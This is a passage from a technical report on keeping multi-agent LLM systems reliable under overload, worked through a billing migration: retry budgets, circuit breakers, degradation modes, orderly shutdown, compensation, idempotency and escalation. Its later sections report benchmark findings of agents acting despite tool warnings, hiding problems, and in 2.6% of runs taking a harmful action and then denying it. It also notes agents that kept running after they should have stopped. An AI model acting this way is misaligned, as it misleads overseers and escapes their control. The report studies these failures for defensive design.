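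The usual remedy is to retry at only one layer. In *APWA* (2026), a system for dividing work among agents, the software attempts each subtask up to three times and then passes a single failure to the manager agent. Agents make this rule harder to enforce because a model can try again without any retry code, so the limit should count calls at the tool itself. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) gives a checklist for the software around a model. One item is that retry budgets don't multiply, and Joshi's own program failed it.

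Google also lets a client retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its total requests, which reduces the worst-case load from nearly three times the normal level to 1.1 times.

The last part of the remedy is to wait longer after each failure and add a random delay, called jitter. If 12 subagents all wait exactly one minute after an error, they retry together and may cause the same error again. If their retries were spread evenly over that minute, one would arrive every five seconds. Jitter is easy to add but often missing. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* examined 200 popular Python projects and found detectable retry code in 23, of which 22 never randomised a delay.

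### Circuit breakers and separate pools

A circuit breaker stops all calls to a service that keeps failing. In HiveMind, it opens when at least half the requests in a 20-request window have failed. It refuses every request for ten seconds, then lets one through as a test. If that request succeeds, normal traffic resumes. In the migration, this would keep 12 subagents from calling a billing system that is down.

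According to the Amazon Builders' Library, a circuit breaker gives the system a second mode of behaviour that is hard to test, and it can lengthen recovery. Amazon prefers to limit retries with a token bucket. Each retry uses one token (a permit, unrelated to a model's tokens), and once the tokens run out, new ones become available at a fixed rate. A breaker also detects only visible errors. To catch a subagent that returns plausible but wrong balances, it would have to count failed checks against the old billing system.

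Separate resource pools keep one type of failing request from using up all the capacity. Google gives the example of a server with 1,000 threads, each handling one request at a time, of which only 100 are normally busy. If 5% of requests hang until a 100-second deadline, they would need 5,000 threads, and about 80% of all requests would fail. Google suggests limiting each client to, say, 25% of the threads.

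Suppose an ordinary account takes a subagent 18 minutes, but 5% of accounts hang for six hours. The average time per account is

0.95 × 18 + 0.05 × 360 = 35.1 minutes

The team's output falls by almost half, and at a typical moment about six of the 12 subagents are stuck. If at most three subagents can work on accounts that have run late, the other nine continue normally. A deadline of 36 minutes would also help by reducing the average to 18.9 minutes. Any helpers should inherit the time that remains, so a helper that a subagent starts after 20 minutes has 16.

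### What happened when researchers tried this on agents?

Agyemang and colleagues built HiveMind after they started 11 Claude Code agents on one account and three failed with connection errors, each after using about 45,000 tokens. The researchers believe all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart, though they didn't test this. In simulations with ten to 50 agents, 73% to 100% of uncoordinated agents failed, compared with 0% to 18% under HiveMind.

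They then removed parts of the system in a simulation of the original incident. Without HiveMind's shared retries, seven of the 11 agents died. With admission control alone, nine died. When they removed only admission control, none died, because the other parts compensated. Limiting the number of simultaneous requests doesn't help an agent that has already received an error and can't continue.

These figures probably exaggerate the benefit. The simulated provider was harsher than the real one, with eight of 11 uncoordinated agents failing in the simulation compared with three in the incident. The simulated agents also seem not to have retried failed requests themselves, whereas OpenAI's standard Python library retries twice by default. With the complete system, two agents failed in one test of this scenario and none in another, so small differences between versions mean little. In tests with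 real local models, which queue excess requests themselves, every agent finished, with or without HiveMind.

*CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for admission control, but for servers like the one in Huang and Liu's tests, where agents compete for the memory that holds their saved results. In one run on DeepSeek-V3, memory was short more than 90% of the time, and recomputing lost results took 49.1% of the total running time. CONCUR therefore admits whole agents instead of single requests, and pauses the rest without discarding their work. Throughput rose by up to 4.09-fold with Qwen3-32B and 1.90-fold with DeepSeek-V3.

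Chen and colleagues argue that a fixed limit would have worked less well because a number of agents that fits at the start may be too many once their contexts have grown. In the migration, likewise, twelve subagents may be manageable in the first hour but too many by the third.

*Cancellation Is Not Enough* compared several remedies for retries on an overloaded model server. Requests normally arrived at 60% of the server's capacity, but clients made up to four attempts each, which could raise the load to 2.4 times capacity. After a burst of less than two minutes, the server delivered no answers to requests made in the following 12 minutes. Cancelling the work for clients that had given up raised the share of requests answered to between 12% and 38%, but service never recovered.

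Google's 10% retry budget restored service, but many requests from the burst were never answered. Coalescing, which attaches each retry to the work already under way for the first attempt, answered every request from the burst onward, though some were late. It suits the migration better because each account matters. If a subagent sends the orchestrator the same question twice, the software should attach the second message to the first instead of queuing it separately.

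### Where the comparison breaks down

Lin writes that Cursor first modelled its agent teams on ideas from distributed computing and organisational design, but that "not all of them work for agents". Its locks and its integrator, both normal in other software, became bottlenecks. Lin concludes that too little structure leads to conflict and duplicated work, while too much makes the system fragile.

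An overloaded model may promptly give a wrong answer, without the slowdown or error messages that let other software detect an overloaded server. In *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping*, Patel (2026) had an orchestrator answer questions from several agents with every agent's full context in its window. Its accuracy was 60% with three agents and 21% with ten, and many answers contained material from another agent's task. When the orchestrator saw the full context of only the agent asking, plus brief notes on the others, accuracy stayed at 90% or above.

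Patel scored these answers by looking for expected keywords, and the agents in this part of the study followed scripts. In tests with real agents, the focused design led by 17 percentage points with three agents and 20 with five. Even so, a monitor that looked for delays or error messages would have missed the wrong answers. Visible faults can also lead to wrong answers. *ChromaFlow* (2026) suggests that repeated timeouts can push an agent to write its final answer before it has enough evidence.

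Task size is another difficulty, because admission control is very hard, Yanacek writes, when a server doesn't know how much work a request will need. Amazon's services therefore return long lists one page at a time, which limits the work each request can require. In an agent system, two customer accounts can look identical in a list when one needs 20,000 tokens and the other 200,000.

Overestimating what agents need also wastes capacity. *TenonAgent* (2026) controls how many agents can share eight gigabytes of memory. Without admission control, the work took 16.7% longer and the system ran out of memory once. But replacing its predictor with fixed estimates left about a third of the memory unused because the estimates were so cautious. It may be better to start with a small allowance and adjust it. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), subagents see a warning when their budget runs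 low and are instructed to request more before it is gone if the work is worth continuing.

A retry also means something different for an agent. Server software usually repeats an identical request, but an agent may choose a different action, and the failed attempt may still be in its context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives a formula for this. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and each later one with probability p₁, the chance of success within K attempts is

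p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹)

Suppose the first attempt has a success rate p₀ of 80%. With three independent attempts at that rate, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.2%. If the failed attempt leaves misleading context that lowers p₁, the success rate of each retry, to 40%, the chance falls to 92.8%. Starting the retry in a fresh context avoids this drop but discards any information gained in the first attempt.

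If the first attempt succeeded and only its confirmation was lost, a retry repeats the action. Engineers prevent this with an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) notes that developers have not systematically built such protections into agents. In the migration, the key should come from the account and the step, such as "account 217, transfer credit". If the software made the key from the model's wording, a rephrased request would get a new key and the customer would be credited twice.

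Finally, a server that drops a request still has its program, but an orchestrator's instructions are in the same window as its work, so shortening the context can remove them. A summary might keep the list of 250 finished accounts and lose the rule that no credit may move before its parent company's account. Joshi recommends restoring rules from their original source after every summary. Similarly, when space runs out, Patel's context builder shortens the notes on less urgent agents but never the context of the agent it is answering.

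### Which signals could reveal overload early?

Queue length is the best-established signal of overload, and the age of the oldest item is also useful. Yanacek recommends recording how long each piece of work has waited. In the queue calculation for the migration, adding two subagents tripled the time to clear a report, so a rising wait could warn of overload while the orchestrator is still keeping up. A short queue doesn't rule out overload, though, because an orchestrator that skims its reports also has one.

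Refusing work can also hide the problem. Yanacek points out that if a server quickly rejects 60% of its requests, the median response time looks excellent. *Cap-and-Track* similarly notes that a strict limit keeps delays from rising, which removes the signal that some systems use to adjust themselves. The migration's software should therefore count the accounts it holds back as well as the reports in the queue.

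Context use is easy to measure and shows when the orchestrator is about to reach its reserve, but it is a weaker guide to the quality of the orchestrator's judgement. In Patel's test with ten agents, the crowded context was only about 2,900 tokens long, or 1.4% of the model's window. The number of unsettled accounts may be a better guide, since Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados found that the number of items mattered more than the length of the text.

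Repeated plans suggest that the orchestrator is no longer making progress. Suresh Babu and Agrawal list repeated actions, excessive replanning, a lack of progress and bursts of retries as signs of a faulty control loop. Their orchestrator has separate budgets for retrying and replanning, and failed repairs count against them. When a budget runs out, the orchestrator has to simplify the task, ask for help or stop. Their experiments tested the repairs but did not measure how early these signs appear, and by the time a plan has been repeated three times, the trouble is probably well under way.

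The evidence for falling delegation comes mainly from one case, Cursor's executor with nine roles. Delegation also falls for good reasons, such as when few tasks are ready, so a fairer measure would compare idle subagents with ready tasks. For example, something is wrong if 60 accounts are ready and five subagents are idle while the orchestrator edits balances itself.

None of these studies measured whether a signal appears before the orchestrator's decisions get worse. A company could test this on a copy of the accounts by adding subagents in steps, continuing well past the point where the orchestrator fails. Google and Yanacek recommend testing servers this way. Such tests would also exercise the protective measures, which rarely run in normal operation and can do damage themselves. During a YouTube outage, a risky load-shedding step by Google's engineers caused a cascading failure instead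 of solving the problem.

The test could measure judgement directly by including reports with known errors. An orchestrator that normally catches 74% of errors should find seven or eight of ten planted ones, but only about four if overload halves that rate, even if the queue is short and most of the context window is empty.

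## What should the system do when it cannot finish everything?

A system that can't finish everything should give up parts of its job in an order its developers chose in advance. *Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) shows how to write down such an order by giving a program several specifications, each for a different set of constraints. While the program can satisfy the strongest set, it follows its preferred specification. If a crash or network fault leaves it able to satisfy only a weaker set, it may also do things that are "undesired but tolerated". For example, it may take the oldest unlocked item from a queue instead of the oldest item overall.

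If B(C) is everything the program may do under the constraints C, then

if C₁ ⊆ C₂, then B(C₂) ⊆ B(C₁)

If some constraints are removed, the program is still allowed to do everything it could do before, and possibly more. In the billing migration, the two constraints could be that the orchestrator keeps up with its reports and that the old billing system is available.

| Conditions | Extra outcomes the company tolerates |
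|---|---|
| Both constraints hold | None |
| The orchestrator falls behind | Late confirmations |
| The old system is unavailable | Accounts left unmoved |
| Neither constraint holds | Late confirmations and accounts left unmoved |

Neither of the two middle rows ranks above the other, which is why Herlihy and Wing use a lattice (a partial ranking) instead of a single list from best to worst. No row includes billing a customer twice, so it stays forbidden however bad conditions get.

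Without such a plan, a system's behavior beyond the expected faults is largely a matter of luck. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007), in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions*, point out that a fault-tolerant system is correct only under assumptions about how many parts can fail at once. When more fail, the system departs from its specification or becomes completely unavailable.

### A simple program behind a complex one

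The second idea is to back up a complex program with a simple, trusted one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they can't verify. A small piece of verified code lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting.

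It may be impossible to tell whether a command to an aircraft or a machine is correct, so Sha's Simplex architecture rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows the rest. The Boeing 777, for example, has a complex, efficient normal controller and a secondary controller that uses simpler rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes Simplex as a general way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

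In the migration, the orchestrator is the complex part. The simple part could be ordinary code that finishes or reverses a half-moved account in fixed steps. If this code can handle 12 open accounts before the next bills go out, it should block the orchestrator from opening a thirteenth. Sha also requires that the complex part can't corrupt the simple one, and that the simple part runs in time and works despite every fault it is meant to cover. An orchestrator that can edit the shutdown code, or use the tokens reserved for it, breaks these conditions.

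The Simplex pattern is harder to apply to language models. According to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), these models fail through faulty reasoning and ignored protocols rather than hardware faults or explicit errors in logic, and how to adapt Simplex to them remains an open question. The pattern's main attraction is that developers can replace the model without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) finds that this holds only under certain conditions, which a widely used way of certifying such systems violates. In the migration, code can check that a credit moves only once, but no fixed test will catch every bad plan.

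### A ladder of modes

A developer can still turn these ideas into a short list of modes. The table is based on an assumed 18 minutes of subagent time per account and excludes the time for checking.

| Mode | Accounts moved per hour | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| 12 subagents | 40 | Nothing |
| Four subagents | 13 | Time: the job takes 30 hours instead of 10 |
| One agent, one account at a time | 3 | More time: the job takes five days |
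| Read-only | 0 | All progress, though agents can still compare records and write a labelled partial result |
| Stopped | 0 | All progress and all further checking |

The system doesn't have to go through the modes in order. Cutting the number of subagents from 12 to four reduces the number of reports, which helps when the orchestrator has too many messages. It doesn't help when the token budget runs out, because each account still takes just as many tokens. If the balances in the new system look wrong, the migration should go straight to read-only work.

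AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends switching to a single-agent mode when coordination between agents fails. Ordinary code should then keep the list of accounts and give the agent one at a time, each in a fresh context, because single agents did badly in Klang and colleagues' clinical tests when they received many tasks at once.

AWS also recommends switching to another model when the usual one is unavailable, and telling users whenever quality has dropped. In read-only mode, the migration system could report that 250 accounts have moved, 150 have not, and nobody has compared the final totals. Without the last point, a reader might assume the 250 moves were confirmed.

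Developers mostly have to build these modes themselves. According to *Agent Mesh* (2026), frameworks for agent teams usually offer only retries, step limits and timeouts.

### When is it safe to stop?

A safe state is one the system can stay in without causing further harm, and which states are safe depends on the task. A research orchestrator can stop after six of ten searches and still deliver a useful report, provided it lists the four missing ones. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its safe state is flight under a simpler controller. A system working on a customer account can stop safely only at certain steps.

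| Last step completed | Which system bills the customer | Effect of stopping here |
|---|---|---|
| None | Old | None |
| Inactive copy made in the new system | Old | The copy gradually goes out of date |
| Old account closed | Neither | The customer gets no bill until somebody acts |
| New account activated | New | None, because the move is complete |

A half-moved account can therefore be worse than an untouched one, and how much worse depends on the order of the steps. If subagents activated the new account before closing the old one, stopping between those steps would leave both systems billing the customer. Closing the old account first could delay a bill, but a late bill is usually easier to correct than a double charge.

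Some steps also can't be reversed, such as emailing an invoice. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether a later action can offset them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group. The migration could hold back all customer emails until the totals match, so that none have been sent if it stops before then.

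### An orderly shutdown

Suppose the migration reaches its soft spending limit with 250 accounts confirmed, 12 open and 138 not yet started. An orderly shutdown has five steps.

1. *Stop spawning.* Code outside the model refuses new subagents and new accounts. *ArcticSwarm* has such a rule: after a soft deadline, its software rejects the orchestrator's requests for new subagent tasks. It is safer not to leave this to the model, since some of the bugs that Rehman and colleagues collected involved agents that kept running after they should have stopped.
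2. *Cancel or drain the subagents.* Seven subagents have only read data, so the code cancels them. Four have already changed something, so they finish their current account and then stop, which engineers call draining.
3. *Reconcile actions in flight.* The last subagent asked the old system to close an account and received no reply. The code queries the old system to find out whether the account is closed, before anyone repeats the request.
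4. *Save a checkpoint.* The code records the last confirmed step for every account.
5. *State what is unfinished.* If the old system doesn't answer the query, the final count is 254 accounts moved, 145 untouched and one uncertain.

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) warns against reporting a cancellation as complete before something confirms it. This matters in the second step because a subagent may send one more request after being told to stop. *ArcticSwarm* ends the orchestrator's wait once every task it is waiting for has been silent for 300 seconds, but silence doesn't confirm a cancellation in the migration, because a silent subagent could still be waiting for the old system to close an account.

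A reply can also mislead the orchestrator if an outside system sends it on accepting a request, before the action has taken effect. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that outside systems should acknowledge an action only once its effect is permanent and visible. The orchestrator should count a task as complete only after every system involved has sent that acknowledgment.

### Starting again from a checkpoint

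A checkpoint is a saved record from which work can resume. Ordinary programs can often repeat their steps from the last checkpoint and get the same result. An agent that repeats a step may write something different, and its tool calls may repeat actions in the outside world. *Tracking State Footprints* describes two ways to handle this problem. The orchestrator can log every model output and tool response and reuse them in a replay. Or it can give a fresh agent a record of what the failed agent read, wrote and left unfinished, and let the new agent work out how to continue.

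The same record limits how much work the system has to redo. If a subagent wrote the wrong credit for a parent company, only the accounts that used that credit are suspect, and the other subagents can continue. The system has to keep the record outside the agents' conversations, since a crash or a summary can erase those.

### Undoing what can't be rolled back

A database can often discard an unfinished change as if it had never happened. A team of agents usually can't do this with another company's systems, so it needs compensating actions, which offset earlier ones. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, give the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. The agent has to cancel both bookings, or the user pays for a trip that can't take place. Database researchers call a sequence of steps with paired compensations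 a saga. If the steps are T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ and the next one fails, the system runs

Cₖ, Cₖ₋₁, …, C₁

RAC records every tool call in a log. After an error, it retries if the problem looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If that also fails, it compensates the logged actions in reverse order. Fixed code runs the compensations, although a model can help find alternatives and missing compensations. On complex problems, Perera and colleagues found RAC at least 1.5 to 8 times better in running time and token use than methods that rely on a model for recovery.

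If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In the migration, RAC would treat an email to a customer as harmless because no tool can unsend it. It would be safer to stop and ask by default about any tool that has no listed compensation.

*POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, in which a dedicated agent keeps a stack of executed actions and reverts them if a measure of severity gets worse. *POLAR* criticises such designs because people can inspect the rollback only after it has run. It instead produces the recovery steps in advance, so people can review them before approving the original action.

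Compensation, or undoing completed actions, is harder when several agents' actions build on one another. Suppose one subagent moves a parent company's $5,000 credit, and another then spends $2,000 of it on a subsidiary's invoice. Reversing the first transfer would take $5,000 from a balance of $3,000. The system has to reverse the $2,000 payment first, but separate logs for each subagent would not show the order of the two actions.

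Few agent systems can do any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### Idempotency is not recovery

Idempotency keys prevent a repeated request from crediting a customer twice, but the system must also determine whether the first request worked. Xu's *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* tested the two separately in November 2026.

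Xu collected 96 responses from two language models to 24 constructed cases and replayed them under ten kinds of fault, including crashes, lost replies and damaged records. The actions added an alert, updated a ticket or changed the status of a case in a test database. A separate record showed what had actually happened in the database. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

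The simplest version of the software had no safeguards. A second version refused unauthorised actions, and a third also kept an ordinary log. The full version added idempotency keys, tamper-evident records, a ledger written before and after each action, and reconciliation, which queries the target after a crash. Xu then removed some of these features. The counts of repeated and unclear actions in the table were the same on both platforms.

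| Version | Actions repeated after a crash or replay | Outcome unclear after a crash | Actions per second on Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 | 319 |
| Permission check | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 | 319 |
| Permission check and log | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 | 163 |
| Full version | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 42 |
| Full version without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | Not reported |

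Without reconciliation, the software never repeated an action, but it also never determined whether the interrupted action had taken effect. The three simpler versions left this unresolved less often, probably because they repeated actions without detecting the repetition. When Xu removed the ledger and related features from the full version, it still repeated nothing, but it recovered in only 200 of 300 trials instead of all 300.

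A later set of trials with lost or delayed replies had similar results. The full version repeated no actions, while the simpler versions repeated 66 of 100. The other 34 were status changes that the database allowed only from a particular earlier status, so the second attempt failed. The migration could use the same protection by letting a subagent activate a new account only if the account is inactive.

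Much of this follows from how the software works, and the exact zeros don't predict failure rates in a real company. The 96 responses contained only 42 distinct actions, no model ran during the trials, and Xu built both the database and the software. A real billing provider may not support idempotency keys. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a local log can't make up for that missing support, and that an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. When the outcome is unknown, *Agent libOS* (2026) blocks automatic retries until it has enough evidence.

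The full version ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one, which matters less for slow work. On Windows, the slower platform, it managed three actions per second. If the ten-hour migration needs five changes per account, its 2,000 changes would take about 11 minutes instead of under two. Reduced availability is a more serious problem. When Xu made the evidence storage fail, the full version left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it does not mark actions complete without evidence.

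### When the orchestrator itself fails

A checkpoint also lets a new orchestrator take over from one that has crashed. AWS calls the coordinating part of an agent system its control plane. AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration* lists keeping the control plane's state only in memory as a common mistake, because one failure then disrupts every agent. *AGENTREL04-BP04 Implement resilient control planes for agent coordination* recommends spare infrastructure, permanent storage for the state of the work, and subagents that can finish their current task during a brief outage, the last of which is the hardest to add later. AWS gives no measurements and its steps rely on its own products, but the advice agrees with the older practice of separating control from daily work.

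Subagents that keep working can become orphans, with no orchestrator to collect their results or stop them. *AnovaX* (2026), a voice assistant for personal computers, gives every subagent a time limit of at most 60 seconds. A separate process checks twice a second and ends any subagent that has exceeded it. Ending a billing subagent this way could leave an account half moved. The migration could instead give each subagent a 45-minute lease, which the orchestrator renews regularly. A half-hour outage would then do no harm. If the lease ran out, the subagent would finish the account it was moving and start no others.

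Replacing the orchestrator too soon causes a different problem. In Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *PANDA*, agents regularly ping one another. If one doesn't answer, several others try, and if they all fail, the system declares it dead after a timeout. With reliable messages, this takes on average

T × e / (e − 1) ≈ 1.58T

where T is the time between rounds of pings. Laws and Nita-Rotaru acknowledge that the system can declare a working agent dead, in which case the agent announces itself again. They report that all tasks finished despite injected faults, but the tasks were questions to answer, so it did little harm if two agents worked on the same one.

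Overload makes it more likely that two orchestrators will be active at once, which could do serious damage in the migration. In the earlier queue calculation, an orchestrator with 14 subagents took an average of 300 seconds to clear a report. If a standby took over whenever a report went unanswered for four minutes, it would often do so while the first orchestrator was still working, and both might then assign the same accounts. The surrounding software can prevent this by answering pings without waiting for the model, but the replies then show only that the program is running.

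Engineers commonly solve this with generation numbers. The first orchestrator is number 1, and its subagents attach that number to every change. When a standby takes over, it becomes number 2 in the shared record, and the software in front of the billing systems refuses any change that still carries a 1. The old orchestrator may keep planning, but neither it nor its subagents can change an account. The new orchestrator reconciles any request already on its way, then gives the surviving subagents the new number.

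### Amazon's case against fallback

AWS advises that every critical dependency in an agent system should have a fallback that starts automatically. An older AWS article, *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, gives nearly the opposite advice. In it, the engineer Gabrielson explains why Amazon almost never uses fallbacks. In a 2019 blog post with the same title, Gabrielson recalls that the argument goes back to a 2006 internal document, "Modes Considered Harmful".

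Gabrielson's main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show delivery times for every product, and each web server kept recent answers in a cache to protect the database. If its cache failed, a server fell back to querying the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, and the direct queries locked up the database. The whole website went down, and so did every Amazon fulfilment centre in the world, because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have lost the delivery times.

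Gabrielson argues that this is typical. Fallback code rarely runs, so its bugs can stay hidden for years. Testing it is hard because engineers would have to recreate the conditions of a real outage. The fallback is also usually worse than the normal method in some way, or the system would use it all the time, and that disadvantage appears when other things are already going wrong.

The migration could repeat the 2001 outage on a small scale. Suppose its 12 subagents look up customer data in a shared record and query the old billing system only if the record is unavailable. When the record fails, all 12 query the old system at once. If this overloads it, the company's normal billing stops as well.

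The objection applies more to some modes on the ladder than to others. Gabrielson defines fallback as using a different mechanism to achieve the same result. Going from 12 subagents to four uses the same mechanism with less load, and stopping doesn't try to achieve the result. Switching to a single agent is a fallback because it uses different prompts and a different workflow. Switching to a backup model is also a fallback, and that model may misread instructions that developers wrote for the usual one.

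### Rehearse it or run it all the time?

Engineers can test fallbacks by causing failures on purpose. AWS recommends doing this quarterly, and lists untested fallback chains among the common problems of agent systems. But with 13 weeks between exercises, a bug that appears at a random time stays hidden for six or seven weeks on average, and developers may change a model or prompt several times between exercises. The exercises also have to be large enough. Gabrielson notes that simulating the failure of one cache would not have revealed the problem in 2001, which occurred only when caches failed on many machines. An exercise for the migration should therefore use a test copy of the accounts and cut off all 12 subagents from the shared record at once.

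Gabrielson prefers to run both mechanisms all the time and treat their results as equally valid, which turns a fallback into failover. Two agents can't safely move the same account, but the migration could send one account in 20 through the single-agent mode from the start, so that mode would have handled 20 accounts by the end. This would reveal broken prompts and missing permissions, but not what happens when the mode has to handle everything.

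Shutdown is easier to practise, because every job has to end. The migration could run in eight batches of 48 accounts and a last one of 16, with the same orderly shutdown after each. A fresh orchestrator would then start the next batch from the checkpoint, with a nearly empty context. The company would test its shutdown nine times and its recovery eight times. However, fast subagents would sit idle at the end of each batch while they waited for slow ones.

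Gabrielson also advises making the normal path more reliable before adding a second one. For the migration, this favours a dependable shared record over an elaborate plan for working without it. The system still needs a way to stop, since the budget can run out even when everything works. A reasonable compromise is to have few modes, prefer those that do less of the same work, and use the others regularly.

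### What to give up last

Safety checks should be among the last things an overloaded system drops, since removing them often saves little. In Xu's tests, the version without a permission check carried out all 100 unauthorised actions, and the versions with one carried out none. The check alone did not measurably slow the software.

The migration's orchestrator should keep comparing balances during overload, even though it spends 1.5 minutes on each report and could confirm more accounts by skipping the comparison. Errors are most likely to get past it during overload, and a list of postponed accounts is better than an unknown number of wrong ones. The migration should therefore give up progress notes first, then speed, then new accounts. As long as it can change anything, it should keep permission checks, balance checks, protection against repeated actions and the ability to receive a stop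 order.

This rule has exceptions, because a check can fail and block safe work, as the evidence storage did in Xu's tests. Xu says developers should set an explicit policy for whether the system stops or continues without evidence. Where delay is dangerous, as in a hospital, they might allow some actions and record that the evidence is missing. A customer account can usually wait, so the migration's code could leave it unresolved and not begin migrating any others until the storage works again.

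## Why do agents fail to escalate problems?

An agent escalates when it passes a problem it should not settle alone to a higher agent or a person. Suppose a subagent in the billing migration is about to move a parent company's $5,000 credit and finds a $5,000 credit already in the new system. The two may be duplicates or separate, genuine credits, and only someone in the accounts department can tell which. The subagent has to warn the orchestrator, which has to pass the warning to that person, and the warning can be lost at five points.

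| Point of loss | Example |
|---|---|
| Not noticed | The subagent never checks the new system for an existing credit |
| Not reported | It finds the credit, moves the second one anyway and reports the account as finished |
| Summarised away | The orchestrator's summary mentions "minor credit differences" |
| Queued too long | The orchestrator reads the warning after the customer has received a wrong bill |
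| Overruled | The orchestrator reads it in time but trusts 11 reports that mention no problem |

An overloaded orchestrator makes the last three more likely. The first two can happen even when it has nothing else to do.

### When is a question worth asking?

An agent should escalate when its chance of error times the loss from an error exceeds the cost of asking. If p is the chance of error, L the loss and c the cost of asking, the rule is

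p × L > c, or p > c / L

Suppose a wrong credit would cost the company $2,000 and a question takes $20 of somebody's time. The subagent should ask if the chance of error is above 1% (20 / 2,000). The expected loss from not asking is $60 at a 3% chance of error, which justifies the question, but only $10 at 0.5%, which doesn't.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost, provided the agent's estimate of p is accurate, and that a consistent bias in the estimate raises the cost. If a subagent estimates its chance of error at 0.5% when the true figure is 5%, it will carry on without escalating, and each such decision will cost the company an average of $100 instead of $20.

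The rule also assumes that whoever answers is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops this assumption for a junior agent that can ask a senior one. If the senior agent is right with probability q, and the cost of the remaining work is small enough to ignore, the junior should ask when its own chance of being right is below

q − c / L

This gives 99% with a perfect senior agent, as before, and 94% with one that is right 95% of the time. Overload probably lowers q, so when the orchestrator is overloaded, subagents should take fewer questions to it and more straight to a person.

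### How well do agents know their own chance of error?

Applying a 1% threshold requires a very precise estimate of the error rate. An agent with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of getting 300 cases in a row right, so it takes roughly 300 correct cases in a row, out of only 400 accounts in the whole migration, to be confident that the true rate is lower.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Even when the researchers told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, the models used very different thresholds for escalating. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at an accuracy of about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at 91%.

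Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as asking a question barely helped by itself. Combined with extended reasoning, it raised the share of correct decisions from 62.0% to 78.8%. Training on worked examples of the calculation brought the model to nearly 100%, but only when the prompt stated the accuracy. Without that figure, the model used a made-up one and scored about 84%, so estimating the accuracy is harder than learning the calculation.

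Long tasks make it even harder for an agent to estimate whether it will succeed. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. They measured how often a successful run had higher confidence than a failed one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence at the last step scored 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on the model's word probabilities scored above 0.60.

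Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. On the BrowseComp test, agents abandoned their line of search 8.5 times per run on average, so a midway estimate often described a plan that they later dropped. Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the end of a run and restarting if confidence is low. That suits research, but a subagent handling a migration may have closed the old account by then. A score of 0.85 also shows only that confidence ranks runs fairly well, not that agents reporting 99% confidence are wrong 1% of the time.

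### Do agents ask when they should?

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts removed or obscured. The agents could ask a simulated person for the missing facts. Most gaps became apparent only after the agents had started work.

| Model | Gaps resolved by asking, database | Gaps resolved by asking, programming | Needless questions, database | Needless questions, programming |
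|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 23.5% | 44.7% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 27.0% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 36.2% | 64.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 34.6% | 45.7% | 73.7% |

All four models therefore failed to ask some necessary questions while also asking needless ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts, but 39.3% when it had to ask for them. The share of needless questions may be somewhat overstated, because the simulated person rejected every question that didn't concern a planted gap.

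*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seventeen models on 263 tasks, each with one version that the agent should carry out and another that it should refuse or query. The models averaged 80.6% on the first version and 59.1% on the second. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. In some tasks, the problem appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent received evidence of the problem from a tool and went ahead anyway.

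In 17.8% of the runs where agents should have refused or asked, they took no harmful action but never said that anything was wrong, so an orchestrator would learn nothing useful from their reports. In another 2.6%, the agent took the harmful action and then claimed it hadn't.

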